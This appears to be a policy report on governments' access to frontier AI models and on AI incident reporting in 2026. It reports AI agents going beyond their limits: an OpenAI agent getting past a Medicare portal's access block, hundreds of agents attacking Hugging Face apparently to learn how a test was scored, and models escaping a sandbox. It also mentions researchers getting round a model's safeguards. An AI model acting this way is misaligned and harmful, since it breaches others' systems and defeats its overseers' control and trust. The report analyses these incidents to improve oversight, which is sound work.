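The British results address part of Marcus's complaint. A public body with nothing to sell tested the model under conditions it described, and found that the model could carry out a long attack on a small, weakly defended network. People gave the model access to the network and told it to attack, but it found its own way through. The tests did not cover Anthropic's claim about thousands of unknown flaws. As the institute itself said, they also did not show whether the model could attack a well-defended target, because the test ranges had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 11 and 60 per cent, by a standard statistical estimate.

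Ball's claim about the trend is harder to check against these figures because the institute did not adjust its scores for each model's size or the computing power used to train it. The institute did describe Mythos Preview as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, which loosely fits his view.

A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiled the public evidence in June, recorded another argument from sceptics, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks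 and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is evidence against Mythos being uniquely dangerous, but much weaker evidence that such models are harmless, because attackers need time and a motive as well as a tool.

### June: the export order

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water, health care and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Some foreign companies could now use Mythos Preview even though their own governments had no arrangement to test it.

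A week later the company released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* described Mythos 5 as an upgrade for Glasswing partners, deployed "in collaboration with the US government", but that collaboration soon broke down.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees and, as worded, British government scientists. Its legal basis was export control law, which lets the Commerce Department restrict, on national security grounds, what Americans send abroad. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as an export under that law, so the order could apply to foreign staff in Anthropic's American offices.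 The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Froman explains in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that a company could hardly sort the users of a widely distributed product by nationality at short notice, and that some of the people who built and maintained the models were foreigners. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so by the company's account the order did not affect Mythos Preview, which foreign Glasswing partners had just received.

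Froman, who is president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists three competing explanations for the order:

- Anthropic had given a South Korean telecoms firm strong versions of the model, and the White House had not approved this.
- The administration was escalating its quarrel with Anthropic, which had tried to keep the Pentagon from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.
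- Outside researchers had got round the new model's safeguards and used it for potentially dangerous cyber work.

Anthropic's understanding was closest to the last of these explanations, since it believed the government had learned of a way round the safeguards. It replied that other models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, could have found the same vulnerability. Which explanation is right matters to other governments because, if the danger lay in the safeguards, better ones would restore access. A quarrel between a company and an administration, however, can cut off foreign users at any time, for reasons unrelated to them.

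The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 back to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to the company's statement in Constellation Research's *Anthropic says Mythos 5 gets approval for small set of select customers*. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the export controls on both models had ended, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5, the stronger model, did not. Access to it still differed between Americans and foreigners, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for more partners at home and abroad.

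Meanwhile, the US government was building a less formal system of control. In June President Trump signed an executive order that promised a "voluntary process" for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that the order ruled out turning the process into a licensing regime and that, according to OpenAI's executives, the process did not yet exist. The White House still asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. In August, according to a CNBC report relayed by The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the government went further and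 began requiring official approval of the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent program. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

China was reportedly considering restrictions too. A commentary in Business Standard describes meetings at which China's Ministry of Commerce and large technology companies discussed whether and how to restrict the companies' best models, mainly by banning exports. Officials also wanted to limit who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups. Some months earlier, legal scholars had met to outline a law that would let Beijing keep frontier systems inside the country or withhold them from the public. None of this was a decision, but an export ban could end foreign evaluators' access to new Chinese open-weight models.

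### How Britain's institute gets its models

UK AISI is a research organisation inside Britain's science and technology ministry, not a regulator. The major developers let it test their models before release under voluntary agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could require them to do so.

An ordinary customer account can't replace such an agreement. The safeguards in a publicly sold model make it refuse many of the requests that a cyber evaluator has to make, so the institute often needs a version with them switched off, which only the developer can supply. The AI Security Institute used such versions for the tests in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

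The British government also relaxed its own rules on pay and hiring. Farrell reports that the institute can offer technical experts double the regular civil-service salary because the ministry counts the cost as research and development, under capital expenditure. A mechanism called "class approvals" speeds up recruitment. Farrell also cites Politico's reporting that the institute's experts are unusually close to the top of government. These arrangements worked as intended in April, when the institute published its results six days after Anthropic's announcement. Two days later, the government sent business leaders an open letter on what to do about the risk.

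Parliament has found it harder to get a meeting with the institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September to ask for an urgent meeting. It had first asked in July and received no confirmation until that week.

### September: Britain loses its early view

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for a set of US organisations only. According to the technology site tbreak, the company said it was coordinating with the US government to add partners at home and abroad. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had declined to give the model to UK AISI, although similar American bodies had it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays that report and notes that Anthropic had never before excluded the institute from its pre-release tests. British officials told the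 Financial Times they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

De Zoete gave a milder account in a letter to Liam Byrne, the committee's chair. In a passage that Kelly quotes, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The company had therefore not singled Britain out, but the wider restriction is worse for global understanding of frontier AI, because at launch no government except the American one could examine the model. De Zoete added that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost early access to all frontier models.

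On 24 September Politico reported a more general cause. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. An unnamed senior US official confirmed this to Politico. The government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners saw them, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays. The official described this as the government's policy for every new frontier model.

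Accounts differ on which models the request covered. Kelly links it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September. Mint treats the withholding of Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic was already complying. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, so the evidence for a wider block comes from Politico's sources and later reports that Washington had reversed it.

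The American reasoning has some force, because a foreign institute with an unguarded copy of a strong hacking model could find flaws in American systems before their owners fix them. But allied countries run much of the same software. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 22 October governments and companies around the world took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. An ally that has to wait for the American review starts its own repairs later.

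The delay would matter less to other countries if American evaluators published what they found, but their centre, CAISI, had stopped doing so. In August, Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre's director lost the job in April, within days of getting it, and the next one resigned after a few months. In September, the only government with access to Mythos 5.1 relied on a small testing body that still published nothing and had no permanent head.

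Anthropic's later figures suggest that Mythos 5.1 deserved outside testing. The company ran several models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5.1 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 21 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. But safety institutes exist to examine behaviour such as escape from a test environment, and no foreign government could test Mythos 5.1 for it at launch.

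### October and after: access returns

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called the reversal a big win for Britain. The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

Narayan's statement did not show that the institute had received Mythos 5.1. Argon is a Google model, whereas Politico's report had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and Narayan did not list the other models, as The Indian Express noted. He said he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

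Firmer evidence came in November and December. UK AISI was one of three outside bodies that tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it on 9 November, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic's public terms also no longer limited Mythos to American organisations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) invited organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access through the company's vetting programmes.

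On 1 December the institute published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a new range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This partly answers the question the April tests left open, whether such models can attack better-defended networks. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. They do suggest that Ball was right not to treat Mythos as a one-off, since within eight months another company's models had gone well beyond it.

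Cavanaugh and Camilleri say Britain was shut out for 17 days, counting from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. Counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, it was 40 days. Both periods are short, and no public evidence shows that Britain missed a danger as a result. But models now improve within weeks, and Britain did not decide when its exclusion would end.

### Dependence on another state's permission

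Britain could reduce part of this dependence by passing a law that requires any developer selling a frontier model there to submit it for testing. The EU already has some power to demand information from developers. A British law would protect the institute if a company decided to stop cooperating, but it would help much less if the US government ordered the company to withhold a model. A company with its headquarters, most of its staff and its main regulators in the United States would probably obey the American order over the British one.

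In September the White House made a request and did not need to issue an order. Anthropic appears to have complied, since its agreement with Britain was voluntary and good relations with its own government mattered more to it. After June, the company also knew what an order might look like.

More money does not solve the access problem either. In October the British government promised the institute another 120 million pounds, which will pay for staff and harder tests. The institute already had both in September but lacked access to the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it do more work that needs no early access, such as researching verification and helping British companies that check AI systems. That would make the institute useful during the next interruption, but ministers still would not learn what a withheld model can do.

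Most countries are in a weaker position than Britain, which has a respected institute, a close alliance with the United States and something to offer developers in return for access. Froman compares American control of frontier models to China's hold on magnets, a chokepoint that a state can open or close at will. Other countries can build on American models that they might lose at any time, or use domestic and open models, largely Chinese ones, that are somewhat less capable. Their safety testers need permission for early access to an American model, but can test a Chinese open-weight model freely once it is released, when anyone who wants to misuse it also has it.

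## AI incidents in 2026 that one country caused and another discovered late

An AI model can affect a country whose government has never tested that model. In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model opened non-public files on an Australian government server, and the Australian government heard nothing about it for twelve weeks. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. Hugging Face discovered the break-in first, and OpenAI took several more days to realise that its agents were responsible.

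Both were serious incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes grave harm, or acts outside its authorised limits. The Australian incident did little damage, but it shows how long a government can go without knowing that a foreign company's model has been inside its systems.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, keeps a web portal where researchers can look up aggregate statistics. During an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The portal blocked its access to some of the information, but the agent got in anyway, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and Australian ministers called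 the direct impact minor.

On 23 November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its response. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on them for the chronology up to 19 September.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Who learned of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent opens non-public files | Nobody |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | OpenAI |
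| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for tip-offs from the public | Nobody new, because the email goes unread |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | Services Australia's security team |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency |
| 17 September | The agency briefs its minister's advisers | The minister for government services |
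| 19 September | The minister's staff alert other ministers' offices | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | The public |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | Parliament hears OpenAI's reasons for the delay |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days between the breach and the email, and dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August. On those dates, OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to tell Australia. A duty to report would have shortened only the 30 days, and OpenAI would have needed better monitoring of the agents while they worked to discover the breach sooner. It found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted a review of its old records, covering billions of test and training runs.

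OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovering the breach and giving notice "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, admitted at the October hearing that the company should have told the affected parties much sooner and had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Albanese had already asked investigators to find out why the government's systems had not detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

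The Australian government was slow as well. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. OpenAI had described the matter as a security vulnerability and sent the email to the address the public uses to report such flaws, and Services Australia handled it as one. Its staff rated the incident's impact "low", and a briefing for the minister stated that it had no regulatory implications. On 19 September one of the minister's staff texted the agency's security chief to ask whether anyone had involved the AI Safety Institute, Australia's counterpart to UK AISI. Nobody had, and the staffer suggested doing so early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

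On 18 September, another part of the government published proposed national standards that might require AI companies to report "rogue" incidents (cmwlsn, 2026, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*). The institute that would have to interpret such reports learned of an actual incident the next day.

Information Age's account of those nine days describes Australian officials dealing directly with OpenAI and mentions no US agency. If the US government knew anything, it did not help the Australian government find out.

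### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies, so this case is less clearly international than the Australian one, although developers in most countries use the platform. The comparison is still useful because the victim noticed the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents under test break into Hugging Face's systems | No public record of anyone yet |
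| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public, without OpenAI's name |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents and moves to contain them | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its agents' role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, publish reports | Outside experts and governments get the details |

METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

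Altman thanked Hugging Face "for the partnership on this". Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute in California, objected that there had been no real partnership, since Hugging Face had caught an intruder that turned out to be OpenAI. The National (2026) quotes Gebru calling the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". The dates support at least part of her complaint, since OpenAI identified its agents four days after Hugging Face had gone public and a week after the attack ended.

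A victim can see that someone has broken in, but often only the developer's records show that the intruder was an AI agent in a test. A few days of uncertainty is a nuisance for a company, but a defence ministry might suspect a hostile state and would have to decide how to respond before the developer had searched its logs. A quick message from the developer or its government could prevent a dangerous mistake.

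Meta and Google have made disclosures similar to OpenAI's, and on 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and confirmed that its agents had taken data from at least five Australian federal and state websites. It also admitted that its agents had written to several internet sites, after reports that they had taken over a German wiki. AInauten quotes OpenAI as saying it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents.

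### Who had a duty to report

Several laws already required someone to report something. None of them obliged OpenAI to tell Australia.

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the European market. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed adds deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Under both, the reports go only to European authorities. The Act also defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, severe damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Opening some files on a statistics server would probably not qualify, even if the server had been in the EU.

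California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers, including OpenAI, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so it doesn't cover the Medicare breach. The state may pass reports of incidents that are covered to the federal government or other Californian agencies, but the law makes no provision for telling foreign authorities. New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027, and its reports will go to the state of New York.

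Ordinary cyber-incident rules mostly bind the organisation that suffers a breach, because legislators did not expect intruders to report themselves. Australian privacy law gives an agency 30 days to assess a suspected breach of personal data. If serious harm is likely, the agency must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* describes an audit which found that Services Australia processed only 27 per cent of its confirmed breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025. In June 2026, though, the agency could not have reported the breach because it had not noticed it, and the files apparently contained no personal data.

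Australia's criminal law prohibits computer intrusion but does not require intruders to disclose what they did, and it is unclear how the law applies when nobody at the company intended the intrusion. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

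In practice, companies decided for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Public databases cannot make up for this. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, runs an AI incident monitor that relies on news coverage, so it could not have listed the Medicare breach before reporters knew about it. The monitor does list incidents of much less concern to governments, such as a chatbot outage that lasted a few hours (OECD, *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services*, 2026).

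### Seventy-two hours

On 3 July, before anyone knew about the Medicare breach, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished a Forbes opinion piece that does not represent the centre's own position. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, and proposes a common window of about 72 hours for companies to report events such as the theft of a model's parameters, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failures of biological safeguards and behaviour outside intended limits.

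The Medicare breach fits the last of these descriptions. If the 72-hour deadline had started when OpenAI discovered the breach, Australia would have heard about it by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did. The rule would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI announced its agents' role within about a day of tracing them.

However, the article does not specify when the reporting period starts. Starting it at the event would be unfair to a company that could not have known, but starting it at discovery would let a company avoid reporting by never searching its records. A workable rule would therefore need to require companies to monitor their agents and keep the logs, as well as set a deadline.

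The article also does not say who should receive the notice. It cites aviation, nuclear power and public health as precedents, claiming that they use similar windows and did not wait for treaties to adopt them. The first claim is roughly right for health and for aviation in Europe. The second is wrong about the duty to tell other countries, which matters most to a foreign government and comes from an international agreement in all three fields.

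| Field | Duty | Who must be told | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | States that the accident may affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency | "Forthwith" |
| Public health | International Health Regulations (2005) | The World Health Organization (WHO) | 48 hours to assess an event, then 24 to notify |
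| Aviation | Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention | The states where the aircraft's owner, operator and makers are based | Minimum delay |
| Aviation in the EU | Regulation 376/2014 | National aviation authorities | 72 hours for an organisation to report after learning of an event |

The nuclear convention has the most similar history. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union made no public announcement until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. States adopted the convention within five months. It covers accidents whose radiation may cross a border and leaves smaller ones to the state where they happen.

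The health rules also cover governments that don't report an outbreak. WHO may act on reports from other sources and ask the state concerned to verify them, and the state must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. Each country must also have an office that WHO can reach at any time. A similar office for AI incidents would have helped Canberra in September, when the first notice of an AI breach sat in a public mailbox for a day and a half.

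These systems work in two steps. The airline, power station or hospital tells its own authorities, and the state then tells other states. For frontier AI, California and the EU have the beginnings of the first step, but states have no general obligation to take the second. Narrower promises include the early warning in the Paris Call and the incident channel between the United States and China.

### Telling the foreign government directly

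Australia has chosen to seek incident reports directly from AI developers rather than through their home governments. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the breach. One was that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Ministers went further, announcing that frontier companies would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents and that a new regulator could impose "significant penalties" for failing to do so, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

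The reporting duty would apply to any frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not published a draft law, a starting date or a threshold for which models the duty would cover. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* describes a duty to report "immediately", but until parliament defines "rapidly", it could mean hours or weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the October hearing that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company would already notify Australia within days.

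A direct duty has an advantage over the two-step model because the developer's government cannot hold back the warning, which is a real possibility given the White House's September request to withhold new models from British testers. But the duty depends on market access. OpenAI wants to do business in Australia, so it has a reason to comply. A poorer country with few paying customers has less leverage, and a developer that sells nothing there may not know whom to call, even though its agents can reach that country's servers.

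If every country wrote its own incident-reporting rule, a company whose agents had strayed into 30 countries would face 30 sets of definitions and deadlines. Australia seems aware of this, as the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for the rapid review mention the country's work on "a global approach to common standards for safety incident reporting". A common form and a list of contact points would be much easier to agree on than limits on development, because they would not require any state to hold its companies back.

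### Whether early notice does more harm than good

A company that reports within three days will sometimes be wrong. It may blame its agents for somebody else's attack, or alarm a government over a harmless visit to a public website. OpenAI's review also covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. If OpenAI had to report every oddity immediately, the trivial cases could make the serious ones hard to spot.

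The Medicare case weakens this objection, though. OpenAI spent about a month checking the facts, and Services Australia still needed until 15 September to confirm the flaw itself. It also checked its own logs to see whether the AI agent had done only what OpenAI described. Any government would want to do that, and starting a month earlier would have made it easier, since old logs get deleted. A first notice can also be brief and provisional. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, operators of essential services must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72, and a final report a month after that.

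The number of reports depends more on the threshold than on the deadline. A rule limited to deaths and injuries would have missed the Medicare breach, while one that covered all unintended behaviour would bring in thousands of trivial cases. Unauthorised entry into someone else's system seems a reasonable threshold for cyber incidents, and it would also cover any intrusions in a government's own tests.

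A stronger objection is that a notice could help attackers. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned that AI is shortening the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is exploited (Australian Signals Directorate, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, 2026). Tony Burke, Australia's cybersecurity minister, said this time had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, HeadTopics reports. If a detailed description of an unrepaired flaw were sent to dozens of governments, it would probably leak before the owner could fix the flaw.

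The same figures support telling the owner at once. The Medicare portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the breach, and anyone else who found the flaw in that time could have used it. The sensible arrangement is to give the owner the technical details privately and immediately, and to tell other governments only the kind of event, the model involved and whether the developer has contained it. Publication can wait until the flaw is repaired. Private disclosure is harder when thousands of organisations use the flawed software, because warning one reveals a weakness in all the others. Intelligence agencies also collect such flaws for their own use, so a developer may hesitate to disclose one to a government it distrusts.

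Companies also have reason not to report incidents, because a report may become evidence against them. The Australian review suggested a criminal offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model. It also recommended exploring protections for those who report incidents and near misses. The offence could discourage the reporting that the protections are meant to encourage, and Piper Alderman notes that the November announcement did not address limits on how the government may use what companies disclose. Annex 13 offers one model. It makes prevention, not blame, the sole purpose of an accident investigation, but leaves prosecutors free to bring a separate case.

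Australia is also withholding the review's findings. It published only the recommendations, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Other governments with old public data portals therefore can't read what the investigators learned from the breach.

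## The network of government AI safety institutes

Australia's AI Safety Institute, which learned of the Medicare breach late, belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The Network's ten members, nine countries and the European Union, compare ways of testing AI models and sometimes run the same test together. It is the closest thing governments have to a standing body for understanding frontier AI jointly. But membership doesn't give governments the right to see a company's model, and the United States, which has most of the frontier developers, seems to have stayed out of the joint tests since 2025.

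### From Bletchley to San Francisco

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed there that frontier models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Their joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), attributes the danger partly to capabilities that "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

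The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each make their own policies, which could differ with national law and circumstances. They also resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety. The declaration did not require any government to test a model or to share what it found.

Britain launched its institute at the summit, and a minister described it to Parliament as the first in the world. The United States announced one in the same week. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff, according to UK AISI's blog.

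At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety policy, to state at what level a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Four more companies signed later. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists twelve that had published a policy, so eight of the twenty had not. None of the twelve was Chinese, although Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had signed in Seoul. The companies set their own thresholds, and the commitments gave no government the power to check them.

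Members launched the Network in San Francisco in November 2024. It consists of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. All nine countries attended the Bletchley summit, but the other nineteen attending countries, including China, India and Brazil, are not members in their own right.

### The summits lose their focus on safety

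| Summit | Main result | Who held back |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on frontier AI risks | None of the governments represented |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Company commitments and a ministers' statement on AI safety | China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | The United States and Britain did not sign |
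| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration listing voluntary initiatives | The United States signed but rejected global governance of AI |
| Geneva, June 2027 | Planned | Not yet known |

China signed the statement at the Paris summit, but Britain and the United States refused for different reasons. The British government thought the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and contained too little about national security. Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn other governments against regulating AI too heavily.

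In New Delhi 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration, which was easier to sign because it required less. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The organisers had also widened the agenda. Bletchley was about the dangers of the most capable models, while Paris and New Delhi also covered investment, jobs, development and access to the technology. Those subjects matter to many more countries, which helps to explain the longer list of signatures. But the signatures are little evidence of how many governments would accept a limit on frontier models.

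After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network's members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and Britain became its coordinator. The new focus on measurement reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain and the United States had removed "safety" from the names of their institutes earlier that year. The word mattered less than it might seem, because the Network had always worked mainly on how to test models and had never decided which models were safe.

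### Three joint tests

In a joint test, several institutes examine the same model and compare their results. The Network published reports on three such tests between November 2024 and July 2025.

The network's first joint test, a pilot led by American, British and Singaporean experts, used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The testers asked the model general academic questions, checked whether it invented facts missing from a text it was given, and tried it in several languages. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' account of the pilot, each institute recorded its method so that the others could see how differences in method affected the results. Members also ran the model on two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, to learn how easily the tools could work together, and had to help debug the code before they could compare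 anything. The network and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American centre's parent body, both published the lessons from the pilot, which concern the procedure rather than the model's scores.

Because the model was open-weight, the exercise could not show whether the members would share access to an unreleased one.

The second exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented at the Paris summit, tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it. The participants gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Human reviewers and another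 AI model both judged whether each answer was acceptable.

The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm, and the human and AI judges did not always agree. A poor score in Telugu could mean that the model was less safe in Telugu, that the translation had changed the question, or that the AI judge had scored the answer incorrectly. An institute that works only in English would miss all three problems.

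In July 2025 the members turned to AI agents, testing whether the agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because they take many steps, and a small difference early in a run can change the steps that follow. A fault in one institute's software can also look like a failure of the model. The participants again treated the exercise mainly as a study of methods.

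The United States is missing from the published lists of participants in the last two exercises. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists the other nine members for the language test, and the AI Security Institute lists the same nine for the agent test. The lists give no reason, and American staff may have helped informally. But the timing fits the change of government in Washington in January 2025, between the first and second exercises.

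### Why a government needs to know how another one tested

Two institutes can test the same model in good faith and report very different success rates. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of completing each simulated cyberattack every time it tries. An institute that allows one attempt per attack will report a success rate of about 30 per cent. An institute that allows ten attempts, and counts an attack as solved if any of them succeeds, will report about 97 per cent. The 30 per cent figure is more useful to a defender who would notice a failed attempt and block the attacker, while the 97 per cent figure is more useful to one who would not.

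UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual cap on how much computing an agent may use also changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the field appears to be advancing.

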